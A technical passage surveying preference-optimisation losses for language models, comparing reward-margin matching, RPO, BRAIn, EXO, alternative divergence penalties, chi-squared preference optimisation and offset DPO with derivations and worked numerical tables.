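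Suppose the close pair has the same four log-probabilities, and so the same implicit margin of 0.4. Its reward margin is only 0.2, so the slope is $+0.2$ and the step narrows the gap. DPO would widen the gap in both pairs, with the same slope of $-0.40$.

The targets are relative to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 0.2 requires the log-probability difference to shift by 2. For the close pair, the rejected response's log-probability is 2 higher under the reference policy, so at the optimum the policy is equally likely to generate either response. The lopsided pair requires a shift of 30.

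Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both $a$ and $b$ but leaves either distance unchanged, so the loss needs no labels. Fisch and colleagues define their loss on unlabelled pairs, which a developer can generate in any number. If a dataset's label contradicts the reward model, $b$ is negative and the training step follows the reward model rather than the label.

The reward model's scores and the implicit rewards each include an unknown constant for each prompt. The loss matches differences between responses to the same prompt, rather than individual scores, because these constants then cancel.

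This method takes only modestly more compute than DPO. Fisch and colleagues note that scoring a response is much faster than generating one, and that the developer can score the whole dataset in parallel. The training loop is then almost the same as DPO's. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, since neither the training loop nor the finished policy uses it.

### When matched margins give the optimal policy

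The policy that solves the KL-penalised objective for the reward $\eta r$ satisfies $a = b$ on every pair. The converse is what training needs: a policy that matches the margins should be that solution. Fisch and colleagues prove this for the squared loss in their Theorem 1, under the following conditions:

- The reference policy gives every possible response a probability above zero.
- The reward is deterministic and finite for every response.
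- The distribution of training pairs covers every prompt and, for each prompt, every combination of two responses.
- The minimum is over all possible policies, not just those that a particular network can represent.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser. It has a loss of zero, so any minimiser $\pi$ also has a loss of zero on every pair. That means $\pi(y)/\pi(y') = \pi^*(y)/\pi^*(y')$ for all responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt, so $\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)$ is the same number for every response. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, this number is 1 and the policies are identical.

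The theorem does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any model can have written the responses, as long as the pairs cover them, which is an advantage over IPO, whose proof requires two independent draws from the same policy. Because the scores are finite, no response gets zero probability, which rules out DPO's degenerate optimum.

The coverage condition is stricter than the proof requires. Margins add up, so a policy that matches the margin between A and B and the one between B and C also matches the one between A and C. The pairs therefore only need to link all the responses in a chain. For the same reason, extra pairs never conflict with earlier ones, whereas IPO's constant targets conflict when the data contain all three comparisons.

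### Pairs that cover few responses

Even a chain through every possible response is infeasible. The earlier case with three responses, A, B and C, shows what can go wrong. Suppose their reward scores are 4.1, 3.9 and 1, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, and the data contain only the pair A and B.

| | A | B | C | Loss on the pair | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.4 |
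| Optimal policy | 0.88 | 0.12 | about $10^{-14}$ | 0 | 4.1 |
| Another minimiser | 0.0088 | 0.0012 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.0 |

The loss is zero whenever A is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as B. The policy in the last row meets this condition but is far worse than the reference policy. A second pair, of A and C, would rule out that policy. Fisch and colleagues' analysis of a single pair has the same limitation, because their Proposition 6 gives the best probability for the rejected response only relative to that of the chosen one.

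Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. It affects every loss that depends only on $a$. They split the DPO loss into a term that uses the preferences and a regulariser that doesn't. If one could compute the regulariser over all possible responses, it would hold every unseen response at the same multiple of its reference probability, with preferred responses above that multiple and dispreferred ones below it. When the regulariser covers only the observed pairs, it depends only on differences, so it doesn't fix the overall level.

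Sampling more responses for the regulariser is slow and still leaves out most possible responses. Guo and colleagues instead treat all the unobserved responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the observed responses. In the example, the policy in the last row would incur a penalty for moving 0.99 of its probability to the hyper response.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only under global coverage. This condition limits $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every policy and every response, so no response may be too unlikely under the reference policy. Without it, the trained policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, even though both methods are derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.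 The penalty is an average over responses sampled from the trained policy, and an offline loss is never computed on those responses. Reinforcement learning that samples from the policy needs the limit to hold only for policies near the reference policy.

The offline form of margin matching has the same weakness, because it too evaluates only the responses in the dataset, though Song and colleagues did not analyse it. Their remedy keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. This method outperformed plain DPO on summarising Reddit posts and on general chat benchmarks.

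Real networks can't adjust the probability of each response independently, as the policies in these examples can, because what they learn from one response carries over to similar ones. Song and colleagues show that this carry-over can even make it desirable for both probabilities to fall, because if the dataset contains only mediocre responses, the probability can move to better ones outside it. Whether it does depends on the network and the data, and matching the margins doesn't guarantee it either way.

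### What β and η control

With $\delta = a/\beta$ for the difference of log-ratios and $\Delta r$ for the raw difference in reward scores, the squared loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(\beta\delta - \eta\,\Delta r\big)^2 = \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\Big(\delta - \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\Delta r\Big)^2.$$

The required shift in the policy's log-probabilities depends only on the ratio $\eta/\beta$. Doubling $\eta$ has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta = 1$ for the squared loss and, in offline training, tuned only $\beta$, between 0.003 and 0.1. Doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged but quadruples the loss. This acts like a larger learning rate, although Adam, the optimiser they used, largely cancels such rescaling. The scale can still matter when the developer adds a supervised loss, because it changes the balance between the two terms.

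Under the Bernoulli KL divergence the optimum also depends only on $\eta/\beta$, but $\eta$ has a second effect. The loss sees the target as a probability $\sigma(b)$, and a large $\eta$ pushes this towards 1:

| $\eta$ | Close pair: $b$ | $\sigma(b)$ | Lopsided pair: $b$ | $\sigma(b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 300 | 1.00 |

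When $\sigma(b) = 1$, the divergence reduces to $-\log\sigma(a)$, which is the DPO loss. At $\eta = 10$, the method still treats the close pair as uncertain, but its loss on the lopsided pair is nearly the same as DPO's. At $\eta = 100$, its loss is nearly the same as DPO's on both pairs, and only pairs with nearly equal scores keep a moderate target. The settings $\beta = 0.1, \eta = 1$ and $\beta = 1, \eta = 10$ have the same optimum, but the second distinguishes much less between the two pairs during training.

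Whether a given $\eta$ is large depends on the reward model's units. The reward model in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 project predicts human ratings of five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and takes a weighted sum, so $\sigma(b)$ is not a calibrated win probability. Sun and colleagues, who scored responses with the same model, searched values of $\eta$ from 1 to 100 for the offline KL form, with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01. Calling a method reward-aware is therefore not very informative without $\eta$ and the typical spread of the scores.

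### Origins in 2024

Margin matching appeared in several papers within a few months. *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, February 2024) derived it using Bayes' rule. The paper treats the reference policy as a prior over responses and makes the probability that a response is good proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. The posterior, the distribution of responses given that they are good, is then the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$.

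This posterior can't be sampled directly, so BRAIn works with a group of responses to the same prompt, which in the simplest case come from the reference policy. Each response gets a target share proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$ and a current share proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss is the KL divergence between the target and current shares. With two responses, this is the Bernoulli KL divergence between $\sigma(b)$ and $\sigma(a)$, with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 1/\gamma$. For the lopsided pair with $\gamma = 1$, the target shares are 0.95 and 0.05. If the winner's target share is set to 1, the loss becomes the DPO loss.

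Pandey and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on an Anthropic dialogue dataset, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With another language model as the judge, DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model won about 67% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses. Replacing the labels with shares within each pair, which adds margin information, raised this to 69%, and comparing all 32 responses to a prompt at once raised it to 74%. Regularly generating new responses from the current policy added less than a point. Each figure has a confidence interval of about 1.3 points.

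Fisch and colleagues proposed the squared version in May 2024 to address DPO's overfitting. They call it reward distillation, after the practice of training one model to reproduce another's outputs. They credit two other groups with finding the same loss independently, one of which developed it for online training and called it REBEL.

NVIDIA followed in June with reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which it used to train Nemotron-4 340B Instruct. After supervised fine-tuning, the recipe had two preference stages:

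| | DPO stage | RPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 160,000 | 300,000 |
| Filter on chosen responses | strict | less strict |
| Starting point and reference policy | fine-tuned model | DPO model, then the previous round's model |
| $\beta$ (range searched) | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.001 to 1 |
| $\eta$ | none | 1 |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Rounds | 1 | 3 |

The RPO stage used the Bernoulli KL divergence. NVIDIA reports that the first round of RPO improved the model on every task, but the two stages differ in data, filtering and starting point as well as in the loss, so we can't tell from the recipe how much the margins contributed.

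RPO also does not undo any overshoot from the DPO stage. Its reference policy is the DPO model, so every implicit margin starts again at zero. If DPO has already opened a large gap between two nearly tied responses, RPO starts from that gap and aims to widen it by another $b/\beta$. Matching the margins would limit the total departure from the fine-tuned model only if that model were the reference policy.

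The abbreviation RPO refers to several methods. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, call their method Iterative RPO. It trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the correct solution, and no reward margin. Other papers use RPO for Relative Preference Optimization and Regularized Preference Optimization.

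### Other losses as special cases

Sun and colleagues turned NVIDIA's loss into a general framework by varying the distance and the target. The following table adapts theirs, with every target expressed as a value of the implicit margin $a$, including its factor of $\beta$:

| Method | Distance | Target for $a$ | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bernoulli KL | infinite | one label, taken as certain |
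| Conservative DPO | Bernoulli KL | $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ | one label and an assumed error rate |
| IPO | squared | $\tfrac12$ | one label |
| Reward distillation | squared | $b$ | reward model |
| BRAIn, two responses | Bernoulli KL | $b$, with $\beta = 1$ | reward model |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | Bernoulli KL | $b$, with $\eta = 1$ | reward model |
| SimPO | Bernoulli KL | infinite | one label; loose fit |
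| Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) | Bernoulli KL | $\eta$ times the difference in win rates | win rates against the current policy |

Some of the matches hold only up to a constant or a scale factor, which does not change the optimum. The conservative DPO loss, for example, differs from the KL divergence by a term that does not depend on the policy. BRAIn's formula matches, but in their experiments Pandey and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over each response's tokens, which gives a different quantity from $a$.

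SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) does not really fit. It has no reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by the response's length, and subtracts a constant from the difference between the two responses before applying the DPO loss. Sun and colleagues include it only for the case where that constant is zero, with a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to length, which they acknowledge is not a valid probability distribution. Even then, the result is not SimPO, because such a reference policy would subtract a length term from the log-probability, whereas SimPO divides by length. To reproduce the division, the reference policy would have to change along with the policy being trained.

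Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a special case of their theorem, with a reward of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. This gives a target of 1 instead of $\tfrac12$, but doubling $\beta$ removes the difference. A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes one fixed score per response, while this reward depends on the pair. A response that wins one comparison and loses another would need a score of both 1 and 0.

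The methods in the table therefore do not all share the same guarantees. The equivalence theorem requires finite rewards, so it does not cover DPO. It also does not cover conservative DPO or IPO on typical data, where constant targets can conflict. IPO's proof needs no reward model, whereas margin matching depends on the reward model's scores being right. In DNO, the reward is a win rate against the current policy, so it changes as the policy improves, and the theorem applies only while those win rates stay fixed.

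## Squared error, KL divergence and other choices of distance

Papers on preference optimisation use the word "divergence" for both the distance $\mathbb{D}$ between the implicit margin $a$ and the reward margin $b$, and the penalty that ties the policy to the reference policy in the original objective. This penalty is normally $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Changing the distance affects how training corrects errors but not the ideal policy, because every distance is zero at $a = b$. The ideal policy does depend on the penalty, because the formula for the implicit reward is derived from the penalty.

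### How strongly each distance corrects an error

The slope of the squared distance in $a$ is $a - b$. In the Bernoulli KL divergence, the terms that depend on $a$ are

$$-\sigma(b)\log\sigma(a) - \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(a)\big).$$

This is the DPO loss for a pair with many labels, where $\sigma(b)$ is the fraction $p$ of labellers who prefer the chosen response. The slope of that loss is $\sigma(a) - p$, which here equals $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$.

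DPO has 1 in place of $\sigma(b)$, which gives $\sigma(a) - 1$. At the start of training $a = 0$, and the slopes are:

| Reward margin $b$ | Squared | Bernoulli KL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

For small margins, the slopes of the two distances differ only by a constant factor of about four. Near zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so the KL slope is about $(a-b)/4$, and a learning rate four times as large would compensate.

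Squared error and KL divergence treat large margins differently. If the three pairs in the table formed a batch, the pair with a margin of 10 would supply 76% of the total push under squared error and 50% under KL. The close pair would supply 1.5% under squared error and 5% under KL. Squared error is the better choice if the margin of 10 is accurate. If the reward model has misjudged an unusual response, squared error lets that one score dominate the batch, whereas KL limits its influence because the KL slope never exceeds 1 in size.

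The drawback of this protection is that KL hardly distinguishes a margin of 3 from one of 10. Once the policy has reached $a = 3$ on the pair with $b = 10$, the slope is only −0.047, compared with −7 for squared error, so a training run of ordinary length will probably leave the largest margins short of their targets. As in conservative DPO, KL also corrects overshooting only weakly. On the lopsided pair, the slope that pulls the margin back towards 3 never exceeds about 0.047, however far the policy overshoots.

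Using the KL distance amounts to conservative DPO with a separate error rate for each pair, $\varepsilon = 1-\sigma(b)$, which the reward model supplies. It therefore adds information to a binary label mainly when the two responses are nearly tied. Offline tests by Sun and colleagues favoured KL over squared error, so this may be enough in practice.

### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers name its two directions inconsistently. Sun and colleagues put the reward model's distribution (the target) first, $\mathrm{KL}[p_b\,\|\,p_a]$, and call this "backward". Their appendix also lists a "forward" version but gives the same formula for it. Viano and colleagues write RPO with the policy's distribution first. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the policy-first order "reverse" and the target-first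 order "forward", so its "forward" is Sun's "backward". The terms "target-first" and "policy-first" avoid this confusion.

The policy-first divergence has a different gradient. With $p = \sigma(a)$ and $q = \sigma(b)$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}[p_a\,\|\,p_b] = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Its derivative in $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which equals $a - b$ because the log-odds of $\sigma(a)$ are $a$. Multiplying by $dp/da = p(1-p)$ gives the slope in $a$:

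$$\sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big)\,(a-b).$$

This is the squared-error slope times a factor that is $\tfrac14$ at $a = 0$ and shrinks towards zero as the policy's preference becomes more certain in either direction.

| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | Squared | Target-first KL | Policy-first KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, large margin | 0 | 10 | −10 | −0.50 | −2.5 |
| Partway to a large margin | 3 | 10 | −7 | −0.047 | −0.32 |
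| Confidently wrong | −5 | 3 | −8 | −0.95 | −0.053 |
| Far past the target | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |

In the policy-first direction, outlying scores affect the start of training in almost the same way as under squared error. When the policy confidently ranks a pair in the wrong order, this direction gives almost no correction, while the target-first direction gives nearly the maximum. As $b$ grows, the target-first loss approaches the DPO loss, which makes DPO a special case of it, but the policy-first loss grows without bound.

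Viano and colleagues say RPO is difficult to tune because its loss is non-smooth. The target-first form is smooth, since its second derivative in $a$, $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, never exceeds $\tfrac14$. Their description fits the order in which they write the loss somewhat better, because the curvature there grows with $b$.

There is a principled case for putting the policy first. The original objective is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and reinforcement learning works on that quantity. A policy flexible enough to equal $\pi^*$ minimises both directions. For a policy that can't, the direction matters. Suppose $\pi^*$ splits its probability between two good responses, A and C, and the network can represent only the two policies below it in this table:

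| | A (good) | B (poor) | C (good) | Target-first KL | Policy-first KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy $\pi^*$ | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The target-first divergence is lower for the spread-out policy, which covers both good responses but produces the poor one a third of the time. The policy-first divergence is lower for the concentrated policy, which almost never produces C. Ji and colleagues call these behaviours mean-seeking and mode-seeking, and argue that mode-seeking is better when a model has to produce one good answer.

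Their method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), samples $K$ responses from the fine-tuned model. Like BRAIn, it turns the rewards into target shares and the log-ratios into current shares, but it minimises the divergence in the policy-first direction. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, EXO improves the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning, for any network. In experiments on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following, EXO outperformed both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in classic RLHF. However, comparing EXO with DPO does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because DPO also drives margins to infinity. *f-PO* generalises the idea to a family of divergences between the policy and its target, with DPO and EXO as special cases.

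### More than two responses

For $K$ responses to a prompt $x$, let $a_k = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$ be the implicit reward of response $y_k$ without its unknown constant, and let $b_k = \eta\, r(x,y_k)$. A loss on these values is usable only if the constant cancels. Sun and colleagues give two such losses.

The KL version has the same form as BRAIn's loss, with shares computed by the softmax function:

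$$q^a_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad q^b_k = \frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_k q^b_k \log\frac{q^b_k}{q^a_k}.$$

Adding a constant to every $a_k$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. The derivative with respect to $a_k$ is $q^a_k - q^b_k$.

The squared version subtracts from each reward the average of the other $K-1$ rewards, written $\bar a_{-k}$ for the implicit rewards and $\bar b_{-k}$ for the reward model's scores:

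$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12\sum_k\big(\hat a_k - \hat b_k\big)^2, \qquad \text{where } \hat a_k = a_k - \bar a_{-k} \text{ and } \hat b_k = b_k - \bar b_{-k}.$$

Expanding the square shows that this is a constant times the sum of $(a-b)^2$ over all pairs among the $K$ responses. It therefore uses every comparison in the group but adds no new kind of target.

Adding a third response can reverse the direction in which an update pushes one of the first two. For example, if responses A, B and C score 4.1, 3.9 and 1, with $\eta = 1$ and the policy still equal to the reference policy, training on A and B alone pushes B down. With C included, the KL slopes are −0.20 for A, −0.11 for B and +0.31 for C, so a step pushes both A and B up. The squared-error slopes, −2.5, −2.0 and +4.5, have the same signs. Each loss's slopes add up to zero, so neither loss determines how much probability the whole group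 should have. Extra responses reduce this problem only by leaving fewer responses outside the data.

### The squared loss as reinforcement learning

If the $K$ responses come from the current policy, the squared version has the same gradient as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a known reinforcement learning algorithm. RLOO builds on REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that samples a response, multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward, and moves the policy in that direction. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the expected reward, but single steps are noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. RLOO uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ responses as the baseline.

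To include the KL penalty, RLOO subtracts it from the reward, so the reward of response $k$ is

$$R_k = \eta\, r(x,y_k) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)} = b_k - a_k.$$

Its update direction is

$$g_{\text{RLOO}} = \frac1K\sum_k\Big(R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_k \mid x).$$

For the squared loss, three steps lead to the same expression:

1. Each $a_k$ appears in its own term and in every other response's average. Collecting these contributions gives a slope in $a_k$ of $\frac{K}{K-1}(\hat a_k - \hat b_k)$.
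2. Since $R_k = b_k - a_k$, the difference $\hat a_k - \hat b_k$ is exactly $-\big(R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\big)$.
3. The gradient of $a_k$ with respect to the network's parameters is $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi(y_k \mid x)$, because the reference policy is frozen.

Multiplying the slope by the gradient of $a_k$ and summing over the responses gives

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta K}{K-1}\sum_k\Big(R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\beta K^2}{K-1}\; g_{\text{RLOO}}.$$

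A gradient step on the squared loss is thus an RLOO step with a different learning rate. Sun and colleagues state this result for $\eta = 1$, and it holds for other values with the rescaled reward. The responses must be freshly sampled from the policy and treated as fixed when taking the gradient. With stored responses, the formula is the same, but its average is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. Margin matching and reinforcement learning therefore differ here only in where the responses come from.

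The online KL version replaces RLOO's factor for each response with the difference in shares, $q^b_k - q^a_k$, which always lies between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues' online runs were more stable with this version than with RLOO. They compare its effect to that of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The analogy is loose, because multiplying every score by ten pushes the softmax shares towards 1 for the best response and 0 for the rest but leaves GRPO's normalised rewards unchanged.

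### Changing the penalty

The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is one of the f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of $f(u)$ over responses from the reference policy, where $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two policies, and $f$ is convex with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out how DPO changes under other choices of $f$.

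For each prompt, the task is to maximise $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(u)$ while the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative in $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, gives

$$r(y) = \beta f'(u) + \lambda.$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, as $\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. The implicit reward is then $\beta f'(u)$ instead of $\beta\log u$.

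This works only if the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Because probabilities can't be negative, each response with zero probability adds another multiplier, which does not cancel. Wang and colleagues therefore require $f'$ to be undefined at $u = 0$. The logarithm meets this requirement because it falls to minus infinity there. Under the chi-squared divergence, which doesn't meet it, the optimal policy can give a response zero probability.

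The shape of $f'$ determines what a given reward difference buys. The last two columns show how far a response's reward must lie above or below that of a response with unchanged probability, in units of $\beta$, before the optimal policy multiplies or divides its probability by ten:

| Penalty | $f'(u)$ | Ten times as likely | A tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\log u + 1$ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
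| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ | $-1/u$ | 0.9 | 9 |
| Chi-squared, $f = \tfrac12(u-1)^2$ | $u - 1$ | 9 | 0.9 |
| Chi-squared plus the usual KL | $u + \log u$ | 11.3 | 3.2 |

Under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, only a large reward difference removes a response, so the policy keeps more of the reference policy's variety. Wang and colleagues observed this when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Moving from the usual penalty to this one raised the share of distinct two-word sequences in the responses from 0.151 to 0.210, but lowered alignment accuracy from 67.2% to 54.3%. The Jensen–Shannon penalty was close to the usual one on both measures, at 0.159 and 66.8%. As the table shows, the same $\beta$ gives each penalty a different strength, so some of the gap may come from the penalty's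 strength instead of its shape.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Variety is one reason to change the penalty, and reward over-optimisation is another. In over-optimisation, the score a policy trains on keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under KL can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 22,000, so the policy can end up producing a single overrated response most of the time, even if the reference policy almost never wrote it.

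The chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it measures how far the reward model's errors can spread. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of its scores on responses from the reference policy, ignoring constant shifts. The average error on responses from another policy $\pi$ is the average of $u\,|\text{error}|$ over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

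$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\text{error}| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|\text{error}|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]}\;\epsilon = \sqrt{C^\pi}\;\epsilon, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[u].$$

The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence between $\pi$ and the reference policy. Penalising that divergence therefore constrains the policy where the reward model's accuracy on the training data is least predictive of its accuracy elsewhere.

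Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, which remains only to keep probabilities above zero. This changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log u$ with $u + \log u$ in the implicit reward. The added divergence lowers the largest factor by which the optimal policy can raise a probability from about $e^{R/\beta}$ to about $1 + R/\beta$, or from 22,000 to 11 in the example. χPO also clips the implicit margin to between $-2R$ and $2R$.

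Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ training pairs and a well-chosen $\beta$, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce. Huang and colleagues' result therefore relaxes the global coverage condition that Song and colleagues found DPO needs. Adding a supervised loss to DPO does not give the same guarantee in general, because the existing proofs assume that mixing two policies in the class gives another policy in the class, which is unrealistic for language models.

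One of their examples shows the mechanism. A prompt has four possible responses, two of them rare, and the reward model has the rare ones the wrong way round because neither appeared in the data. The true rewards are ½ for the safe response, 1 for the underrated one and 0 for the others, while the reward model gives the overrated response 1 and the underrated one 0. With ten training examples, the closed-form policies are:

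| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

At equal $\beta$ the two methods differ greatly, mostly because χPO's penalty is stronger, and raising DPO's $\beta$ to 0.5 recovers nearly all of the loss. χPO's theoretical advantage appears as the dataset grows and the misjudged responses become rarer. Its shortfall against always giving the safe response then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas DPO improves far more slowly, even with its best $\beta$. In the second row, DPO has also made every response in the data less likely, which is an example of likelihood displacement.

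The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet in practice. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities the developer does not know, and the constant in the bound grows like $e^{2R}$. The proof also assumes a limit on the implicit margin between any two responses, including ones outside the data, but the loss does not enforce this limit. In the earlier example, the data contained only A and B, and a policy put 0.99 of its probability on C. Both observed responses have ratios $u$ far below 1, where $u + \log u$ nearly equals $\log u$, so matching margins with the new implicit reward still gives that policy a loss of nearly zero.

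The chi-squared term can also make training unstable. Viano and colleagues found this in 2026 when they extended the term to their own losses combining labels with ratings, although it gave them the better coverage guarantee in theory. The instability probably arises because $u$ is the exponential of a log-ratio summed over a whole response. The slope of $u + \log u$ with respect to the log-probability is $u + 1$, so a response whose log-probability has risen by 20 gets a weight of about 500 million. Clipping prevents such large steps by setting the gradient to zero outside the permitted range, but it also stops training from correcting a pair that is very far in the wrong order.

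*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the chi-squared penalty with a squared loss on probabilities, which replaces the logarithmic loss, to handle corrupted labels and protect labellers' privacy. Errors in probability can't exceed 1, so a single wrong label can add only a limited loss, whereas DPO's loss grows without limit as the policy becomes more confident in the opposite ranking.

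## Losses that combine the label with the margin

Margin matching ignores the label, because the two reward scores already imply which response should win. Another family of losses keeps DPO's classification loss on the label and uses the margin only to shift it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(a - m).$$

The offset $m$ can be the reward margin $b$, some function of it, or a constant. With $m = 0$ the loss is DPO's. Its slope in $a$ is $-\sigma(m - a)$, which is DPO's slope moved to the right by $m$. For the lopsided pair, with $m = b = 3$, the slopes are:

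| Implicit margin $a$ | DPO | Offset of 3 | Matching, target-first KL | Matching, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −0.45 | −3 |
| 3 | −0.047 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.0025 | −0.047 | 0.045 | 3 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | −0.0009 | 0.047 | 7 |

Both matching losses have zero gradient when the implicit margin equals the reward margin, and above that point their gradients reduce the implicit margin. The offset loss still has half its maximum gradient at that point, and its gradient never changes direction. The offset is therefore a soft floor, and training keeps raising the implicit margin above it, ever more slowly but without limit. With one label per pair, the optimum is as degenerate as DPO's.

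The offset does change the spacing between pairs. If training could adjust each margin freely, $a$ would eventually grow like $m$ plus the logarithm of the number of steps. By the time DPO has brought both pairs to $a = 4.6$, the offset loss with $m = b$ has brought the close pair to 4.8 and the lopsided pair to 7.5, a gap almost as large as the one between their reward margins.

A floor on the margin makes sense where the reward model may understate a difference, such as that between a program that runs and one that crashes. It makes less sense for near ties, because the margin still grows without limit based on one unreliable label.

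### DPO with an offset

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) derives the loss by adding Gumbel noise to each response's implicit reward. The chosen response's noisy reward then exceeds the rejected one's with probability $\sigma(a)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. It exceeds it by more than $m$ with probability $\sigma(a - m)$, and the paper's method, ODPO, maximises this second probability.

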